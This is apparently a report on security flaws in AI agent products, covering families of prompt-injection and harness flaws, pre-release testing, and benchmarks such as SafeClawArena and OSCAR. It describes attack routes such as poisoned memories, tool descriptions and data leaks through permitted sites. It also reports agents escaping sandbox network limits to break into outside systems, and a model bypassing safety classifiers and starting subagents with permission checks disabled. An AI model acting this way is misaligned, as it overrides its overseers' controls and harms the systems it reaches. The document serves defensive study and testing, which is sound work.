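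Some vendors' reasons for excluding reports support the view that these flaws have structural causes. OpenAI said that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Piao and colleagues took their paper's title from Google's phrase about abuse risks being inherent to product features. They take such statements to suggest that vendors are shipping products they accept they can never fix, or at least not directly. If so, the flaws with the most structural causes are also the least documented, because vendors exclude reports of them.

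Academic research has the opposite bias. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* reviews 85 papers, of which 66% concern attacks on what an agent reads, such as prompt injection, and 4.7% concern attacks on what it does, such as misusing tools. These shares reflect what researchers like to study, so they measure how common prompt injection is no better than OpenClaw's advisories, where it hardly appears.

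AI tools have since changed how many flaws people find. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US firms, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, early access to a model that is very good at finding flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, estimates that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. Outside researchers who had worked only on these US firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

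Mosk studied software in general, not agent products, and points out that disclosures depend on what people look for and choose to publish, as well as on which flaws exist. A rise in disclosed agent flaws during 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the products got worse or that repairs failed. Selective reporting explains the number of disclosed flaws better than their similarity. It can leave out products that resisted attack and make a family look larger than it is, but it cannot cause the same check to fail in six companies' products.

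### Four disclosures in July, and one alleged flaw

The press has been quicker to find a common cause. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, described four pieces of research from about ten days in July under a headline calling the flaw "the same one". They included Manifold's simulated click in Claude in Chrome and an attack on an agent's memory. Adversa AI recommended the article, saying it showed that the flaws in all four came from the lethal trifecta, Willison's combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Adversa's summary lists the Claude extension and the simulated click as separate disclosures, although they are the same disclosure.

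The trifecta does not fit even that example, because Manifold's attack did not expose the model to outside text, and the published accounts don't show how an attacker would receive any data. Checking that a click is genuine would stop this attack but would not protect against a poisoned memory.

In all the disclosures, the agents had access to valuable things and could act on them. Constantin makes this point clearly, and it is useful to readers who are about to connect an assistant to their email. But it is too broad to explain the flaws, because it is equally true of agents that nobody has compromised.

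### More robust models, or limits outside the model

People who accept a structural cause still disagree about the remedy. Some would train models to resist manipulation and add detectors that screen the models' input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead favours treating the model as untrusted and having ordinary software check every action it requests against a fixed policy.

The differences between models in the Dynatrace study suggest that training has helped. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* also found that explicitly marking untrusted content works when the underlying model is well enough aligned. But a model with a low average failure rate may still misread an ambiguous request or behave differently when an attacker changes a few words.

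Outside limits can be stricter. Rashidi summarises a system that checks each tool call before it runs and that cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy. That result assumes that the checking software is secure and that somebody has written the right policy. Rashidi points out that none of the enforcement research in the review studies what happens when the policy is wrong. The gaps in developers' denylists suggest that policies will often be wrong.

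A limit may also fail to separate harmful actions from normal ones. The sandbox in OpenAI's Codex CLI controls where the agent can write, but it can't distinguish a poisoned configuration file from the normal ones that projects contain. Tracking where information came from would help, but a model mixes everything it reads, so for now the only safe assumption is that its output depends on all of its input. Once the model had read one email from a stranger, the harness would have to treat everything it wrote afterwards as untrusted, which would make the assistant nearly useless.

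The strongest objection to limits set outside the model is that capable models may break them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's agents got around the network restrictions on their sandboxes by using a shared service meant for downloading software packages. With no outside attacker directing them, they broke into systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

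The paper's answer is that the limits were incomplete, because the package service would make other requests on the agents' behalf. That is right, and data left Copilot through Teams and Bing in the same way. But the answer is only modestly reassuring, because the engineers at OpenAI presumably thought their sandbox was complete. Engineers can at least inspect the rules of an outside limit and narrow them. A narrower rule, correctly enforced, does not permit anything the old one blocked, whereas retraining a model does not guarantee that it will still refuse everything it refused before.

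The paper supports using both approaches, and which should come first depends on the family. A more robust model would not have stopped MCPoison or the early Claude Code trust flaws, while a fixed policy is little help when instructions in an email lead an assistant to forward a contract to someone the user often writes to. Vendors should not leave a check to the model's judgement when software can make it definitively. Training is most valuable for requests that software cannot check this way.

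### How strong the case is for each family

| Family | Structural case | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overbroad origin trust | Strong | Six companies made the mistake, and later attacks used what repairs had left in place |
| Outbound channel | Fairly strong | Three large vendors overlooked permitted routes, and Copilot's flaws kept returning |
| Premature project trust | Moderate | Four companies are affected, but each can repair its own product |
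| Memory poisoning | Plausible | Repairs left outside content able to enter memory, but there is no different design to compare |
| Tool confusion | Mixed | Poisoned descriptions have a structural cause, while name collisions are ordinary bugs |
| XSS-to-injection chain | Weak as a separate family | The web flaw is ordinary, and the lasting cause is origin trust |

Of the six families, overbroad origin trust has the strongest case for a structural cause, because the design behind it is easy to identify and Brave offers at least one different design to compare. Outbound channels have no such comparison, and it is hard to see how a useful agent could avoid the risk altogether.

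*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes the cause of premature project trust as structural but not permanent. The exposure recurs because every current coding agent reads its configuration from files, but a single vendor can remove it by asking for confirmation before applying that configuration. The same may prove true of memory poisoning if someone builds a product that reliably records where each memory came from.

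Simple rules handle two kinds of tool confusion, changed approvals and name collisions, but no simple rule stops a model from following a false tool description.

The evidence for a structural cause is stronger for flaws in command filters, which fall outside the six families, than for any of the six. Adversa tested a set of popular products, and the only one that withstood the tests had a different design. Prompt injection also has a structural cause, but its frequency depends so much on training that two products with the same architecture can have very different risks.

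## What to test before release

Models differ so much in how well they resist prompt injection that developers now measure this resistance before releasing a new model. They place instructions in material the model will read during a task, then count how often it obeys them. This test is useful, but it measures only the model, and many of the flaws vendors have had to repair were in the harness.

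### What developers and governments measure

Developers publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, covers writing code, calling tools, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing the web. When a safety classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's products can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The injection tests included this fallback, which is good practice because the resistance of a customer's agent depends on which model answers. Fable 5.1 did better than any earlier Anthropic model on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

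According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios against a browser agent running Claude Opus 5, which was released in July. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, with one exception in a different setting, where the model was more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) says this exception involves text that users paste into the conversation. The claim in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model is more resistant to prompt injection than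 Opus 5 is therefore true for web pages and tool results, but not for a suspicious email that an employee pastes in and asks about.

Pasted text is a hard case because it arrives inside the user's message, where instructions normally appear. The harness can help by detecting when the user pastes text and marking it off from the rest of the message. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the things developers should handle through their prompts and harnesses.

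OpenAI's failure rates also depend on how an attacker's instructions reach the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low rate when attackers put the instructions directly into the chat, and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content. Attacks on agents mostly arrive the second way, so a company choosing a model for an agent should ignore the rate for direct chat.

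Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a large public competition in indirect prompt injection. The team includes staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Because three of these organisations develop AI models, the study was a joint project rather than an official inspection. An open competition brings in more varied attacks than one company's testers are likely to think of.

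### The arithmetic of rare failures

An attacker can try more than once, so a 1% success rate per attempt understates the risk. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others. Real attempts usually aren't independent. The table compares the formula's predictions, based on the first row, with Gray Swan's results for an older model, which The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

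| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The prediction is close for ten attempts but far too high for 100. It was even further off for Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts were independent, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%.

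The likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the model always fails one and never fails the rest. Its average failure rate is 1%, and it is still 1% after 100 attempts at every task. Whenever tasks differ in difficulty but each keeps a fixed failure rate, the formula overstates the attacker's chances. It can understate them if the attacker learns from each failure. In the MemGhost experiments, five handwritten types of injection never worked against two models, but most of the emails from a trained system succeeded against both. The 63% is therefore a rough guide to what repeated attempts can achieve, not an upper or lower limit.

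An attacker can also target many people once each. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 points out that one malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes. At an average success rate of 1%, the attacker can expect ten successes, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But assistants that run the same model and receive the same email will tend to fail together, so most mailings might compromise no one while an occasional one compromises hundreds of people.

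A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.99%, so 300 clean trials rule out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

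Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. By the same calculation, this rules out only failure rates above 2.3%, if each scenario counts as one trial. A model that failed 2.3% of the time would have about a 90% chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent attacks. The true rate may be far lower, but the result is not strong enough to call the problem "solved". In August, Zenity demonstrated prompt injection against Claude in Chrome, which was possibly running an older model.

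These limits also assume that the trials resemble what attackers will do. Three hundred copies of one email are closer to one trial than to 300. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar caution about different tests, which measured how well the model's training in good behaviour carries over to new situations: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

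Some failures are too rare for pre-release tests to catch reliably. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Very occasionally, it started subagents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, with no attacker involved. A test of 300 tasks would have about a 3% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs 0.01% of the time. Monitoring after release has to find the failures that tests miss, and the harness has to prevent the model from switching off permission checks.

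### What a perfect injection score would have missed

Injection tests would not have caught ShadowPrompt, ClaudeBleed or the other cases of overbroad origin trust. Testers could not have found the flaw by studying the model's answers, because the harness never included the request's sender in the model's input. The same is true of XSS-to-injection chains.

An injection test can catch only some kinds of tool confusion. It can catch poisoned tool descriptions if it puts the instructions in the descriptions, as MCPTox did. It would not have caught WeKnora's name collision or MCPoison. In both cases, the model or the user made a reasonable choice, but the harness then ran the wrong thing.

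Whether an agent passes a memory-poisoning test depends on what the testers count as a failure. SpAIware began when ChatGPT obeyed a web page and saved a false memory. ChatGPT would have passed a test that looked only for immediate harm, but failed one that counted the unwanted memory or continued into a second session. None of these tests would have caught MemoryTrap, because a script rather than the agent edited the memory files.

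Developers should test an outbound restriction by assuming the model has already obeyed the attacker and checking what can get out. In the case of EchoLeak, a test of the model behind Copilot would have found that it sometimes obeyed strangers' emails, which Microsoft already expected. Microsoft needed to know that a site on its permitted list would forward a request anywhere. Testers can miss such a route if the model is highly resistant, because a test never reaches the route if the model never obeys. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in the coding environment that VentureBeat describes, but a tester could not have learned from that result whether the surrounding product allowed domain name lookups.

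An injection test would have missed the two Claude Code trust flaws, which attackers could exploit without the model making a mistake. It could have caught the Copilot settings flaw, which began with hidden instructions. But a better score on the test would only have made that attack less likely, because the agent could still have relaxed its own permissions.

### One property to verify for each family

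Each family of flaws involves a different missing check, so developers can make that check a requirement and test whether the product meets it. The last column lists changes that should prompt a new test.

| Family | Property to verify | Test again when |
|---|---|---|
| XSS-to-injection chain | No page that can command the agent will run an outsider's script, and this includes suppliers' pages and old pages still online | A trusted site gains a page or a supplier's code |
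| Overbroad origin trust | Every command has a verified sender, and a script's action never counts as the user's | A new feature lets a page, extension or local program start a task |
| Tool confusion | Every call reaches the tool the model chose, and approval lapses when the tool's description or command changes | The product supports a new kind of tool or changes how it names them |
| Memory poisoning | Outside text cannot enter memory without a mark of its source | The product can read from a new source or store a new kind of memory |
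| Outbound channel | Private data cannot leave by a route that the product permits for another purpose | The product permits a new site, displays a new format or gains a tool |
| Premature project trust | No project file takes effect before the user accepts it, acceptance lapses when the file changes, and the agent cannot relax its own permissions | The product starts to read a new file or setting |

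Command filters fall outside the six families, but they also need a property to test. The harness should run a command without asking the user only if it can determine what the shell will do with it.

Most of these properties can be tested without statistics. A harness that ignores a changed tool description once will ignore it every time, so one failure is enough to reject the release, and repeating a successful test 300 times adds little. The difficulty is finding every kind of message that can start a task, every file the product reads when it opens a folder, and every request the product can cause.

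Outbound channels are the hardest to test completely. Developers can record all the traffic that leaves a test machine and treat anything unexpected as a finding. That would expose a domain name lookup even if nobody had thought to list it as a possible route. It would not catch a leak like the one through Hugging Face's download counts, where every request looked normal, so someone also has to consider what an outsider could learn from permitted traffic.

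The XSS property is the least practical to verify, because nobody can prove that a large website has no scripting flaws. Shortening the list of pages that can command the agent is more productive, since fewer pages then need checking. A product that properly verified each sender would depend even less on the security of any page.

Some current products would fail the tests in the table. Anthropic's documentation does not mention a field that records the source of a Claude Code memory, and Claude in Chrome has a mode designed to act without asking the user. Vendors are unlikely to hold back a release because it lacks a property that no competitor's product has. They could still test for the property, disclose that it is missing, and limit what the product can do until they add it. For example, the product might ask the user before a memory with no recorded source affects a payment or an email.

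The injection score is the right measure for the case where an injected email leads an assistant to forward a contract using a permission it already has. The table has no yes-or-no test for this case. Developers should report the score for the combination of model, prompts and tools they ship.

### SafeClawArena: four ways into a personal agent

*SafeClawArena*, a benchmark for OpenClaw and similar agents, tests more than the model. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compare such an agent to a computer. Its gateway corresponds to the operating system, its skills to installed applications, and its plugins to extensions that run with the system's own privileges. From this they take five principles that ordinary computers are designed to preserve: keeping programs apart, giving each only the permissions it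 needs, protecting stored files from tampering, checking data that crosses a boundary, and separating data from instructions.

The researchers turned the principles into 406 tasks: 100 about malicious skills and plugins, 60 about tampering with memory or settings, 146 about credentials leaving the agent, and 100 about instructions hidden in documents. Each task ran in a fresh container with the real agent software and a simulated version of Google's office services. The researchers planted uniquely marked credentials beforehand. A program then judged the results without using a language model. It searched for the marks in nine places where they should not appear, such as outgoing messages, memory and log files. For memory attacks, it restarted the agent and checked whether the planted text changed what the agent did next.

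The study tested five models on three platforms: OpenClaw; NemoClaw, which runs the gateway and the tools as separate users; and SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with many added defences. Attacks succeeded between 20.2% and 69.7% of the time. The table gives success rates for three of the models on the least and most protected platforms.

| Model and platform | Skills and plugins | Memory and settings | Credentials leaving | Hidden instructions | Overall |
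|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 77.0% | 76.7% | 67.8% | 61.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.4, SeClaw | 24.0% | 30.0% | 14.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 67.0% | 53.3% | 32.2% | 58.0% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeClaw | 34.0% | 61.7% | 41.1% | 71.0% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 54.0% | 10.0% | 8.2% | 17.0% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SeClaw | 18.0% | 31.7% | 17.1% | 23.0% | 20.9% |

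Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw with every model, and never on SeClaw. A plugin runs as part of the gateway, so the model cannot refuse it. SeClaw prevents the attack by not loading plugins bundled with skills, but this means its users can't use those plugins. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that much of SeClaw's advantage comes from removing features like this one.

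The added defences did little for some models and seem to have made parts of the agent worse. Niu and colleagues attribute this to leaks moving from one place to another. On OpenClaw, the model wrote notifications in free text and could leave out a password. SeClaw used a form instead, and some models put the password in a field because the form required something there. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on SeClaw in three of the four groups, although the difference on memory and settings was five tasks out of 60 and could be chance.

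Niu and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from SeClaw's defences, as the overall rate of successful attacks fell by only one percentage point. But the results differed across the four groups of attacks. Successful attacks through skills and plugins fell from 54 to 18, while those on memory and settings rose from six to 19. A vendor who looked only at the total would miss that the defences had reduced one large risk and apparently increased another.

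The study also measured whether each of SeClaw's defences reduced the attacks it was meant to stop. Auditing the privileges of skills lowered the attacks' success rate by 28 points. Screening incoming text with a second model lowered it by six points, and auditing memory by only one. Both weak defences were installed and running, so a buyer comparing feature lists would have given SeClaw full credit for them.

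The 70% figure includes tasks in which the user makes an ordinary request and the agent carelessly leaves a credential in a log, with no attacker taking part at that moment, so it doesn't measure the chance that a stranger's attack will succeed. Newer models have replaced all five models tested, and Opus 4.6 was already far more resistant than the others in three of the four groups. The benchmark also assumes that instructions presented as the user's really come from the user. It would therefore have missed the changeable display names behind many of OpenClaw's own advisories, and it tests memory and outbound channels better than origin trust.

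### OSCAR: flaws inherited from libraries

Agents also inherit flaws from the open-source libraries their tools depend on. A conventional scanner can report that a product includes a vulnerable library, but not what the flaw does when an agent uses that library. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the damage spreads.

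Researchers began with 52 known flaws in 49 projects used by agents' tools and MCP servers. For each flaw, they set up the conditions that trigger it, ran a complete agent task and recorded what happened. The flaw had a security effect in 51 of the 52 cases. This result is unsurprising because the researchers chose inputs to trigger the flaws, and it does not indicate how often the flaws would matter in normal use.

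In 32 of the 51 cases (62.7%), the effect reached the text that the model reads. For example, a file-reading tool might open a private file outside its permitted folder and return the contents, which the model could then repeat elsewhere. In another 15 cases, the effect reached the tool's result, but the harness removed it or lost it when converting the result. In the last four, it never left the underlying program. A tester who watched only the model would have missed these 19 cases, even though the tool might already have read or changed something it should not have.

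A system called OSCAR automates this analysis. It runs the same task once with the vulnerable library and once with the repaired one, then compares the two runs from the program up to the model's input. It uses the public description of the flaw and its patch to decide which differences matter. On a separate set of flaws, OSCAR was 96.0% accurate in determining whether there had been a real effect. Its F1 score, which combines how many effects it found with how many of its findings were right, was 96.4%. It located the furthest point the effect reached in 24 of 28 cases. In tests on ARIS, an open-source system for automated research, with five different agent harnesses, OSCAR found further effects from known flaws in ARIS's libraries.

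OSCAR helps a developer with a long list of vulnerable libraries decide which to deal with first. It does not discover new flaws or estimate how likely anyone is to trigger a known one. An effect that reaches the model deserves particular attention because the model can pass it on to another tool, but an effect that stops earlier may still be serious.

### Retesting after each repair and each new tool

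A repair should have to pass the tests for its whole family of flaws, not just block the reported attack. After Anthropic's January repair to the Claude extension, Koi retested only its own attack. Testing whether every command had a verified sender would have exposed the gap behind ClaudeBleed. The same approach would have required Anthropic to check every kind of project setting after the first flaw in Claude Code's trust dialog. After EchoLeak, it would have required Microsoft to check every permitted site that fetches URLs.

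OSCAR's paired runs are a good model for testing a repair. Running the old and new versions on the same tasks shows whether the repair changed the faulty behaviour, and can also reveal other changes. SafeClawArena's results are a reason to include tasks from other families of flaws, since a defence can move a leak instead of stopping it.

New tools need testing too, because each can combine with every tool the agent already has. Ten tools form 45 pairs, 20 form 190, and a twenty-first adds 20 more. Most pairs are harmless, so developers can narrow the list by checking whether the new tool brings in outside text, reads private data or sends anything out. These are the three parts of Willison's trifecta, and developers can then test the new tool with the tools that supply the missing parts.

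A new model also counts as a change, even if the harness stays the same. Moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have made a company's agent more resistant to malicious web pages but less resistant to malicious pasted text, and averaging the two results might have hidden the decline.

### Cost, hindsight and weekly releases

SafeClawArena's comparison took 6,090 runs, each with a commercial model and a fresh container, and few small projects could afford to repeat that for every release. Most of the properties in the table are much cheaper to check. OpenClaw's developers already have an automated test to check that a stranger with a listed username cannot get in, and it costs almost nothing to run. The expensive measurements of model behaviour can wait until the model, its instructions or its tools change. A team that can run only one kind of test should start with the yes-or-no properties,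 unless its agent can send messages or spend money without asking. Such a team cannot responsibly skip the injection test.

Such tests are partly limited to flaws people already know about, since each row of the table comes from public cases. But old flaws are a fair guide to new ones, as the search rules written from OpenClaw's earlier advisories showed. SafeClawArena is also based on general principles instead of a list of past attacks, so its designers included log files and gateway settings that earlier benchmarks had neglected.

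Hindsight is a bigger problem when developers word the properties. After ShadowPrompt, a reasonable engineer might have required that only claude.ai may send prompts. Anthropic's repaired extension would have passed that test but remained vulnerable to ClaudeBleed. "Every command has a verified sender" is a better requirement, but easier to write after seeing both attacks. Developers can reduce the problem by having someone who did not write the repair also write a test for it, but they cannot eliminate it, which is a good reason to keep paying outside researchers.

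Products also change faster than published evaluations can follow. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 three weeks later, then announced its next models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Before the November announcement, it also released Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick, repetitive work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports a large improvement in its resistance to injection. Published evaluations of whole products take months and are usually out of date when they appear, as SafeClawArena was. A company's own automated tests can keep up with weekly releases because they run whenever the code changes.

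Tests before release can't cover changes that others make later, such as when the operator of an outside MCP server alters a tool's description. The tests should therefore confirm that the product detects a changed description and asks for approval again.

The most serious objection is that design matters more than testing. Brave's assistant does not need a test for scripts on a trusted website because its interface does not come from a website, and SeClaw stopped malicious plugins by not loading them. Before anyone wrote an attack, a reviewer with a diagram of the Claude extension could have asked who else can run code on claude.ai. The record of Copilot's outbound routes suggests that tests can find individual mistakes in a poor design for years without anyone questioning the design.

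Design review should therefore come first, to decide which properties the product must have, but it is a poor way to check whether the finished product has them. SeClaw's memory audit is designed to protect the agent's memory, but it stopped almost nothing in the tests. AutoGen Studio's design included a login check for the service behind AutoJack, but nobody had implemented it. Anthropic's permission checks were presumably well designed too, but some were broken when Mythos 5.1 encountered them.
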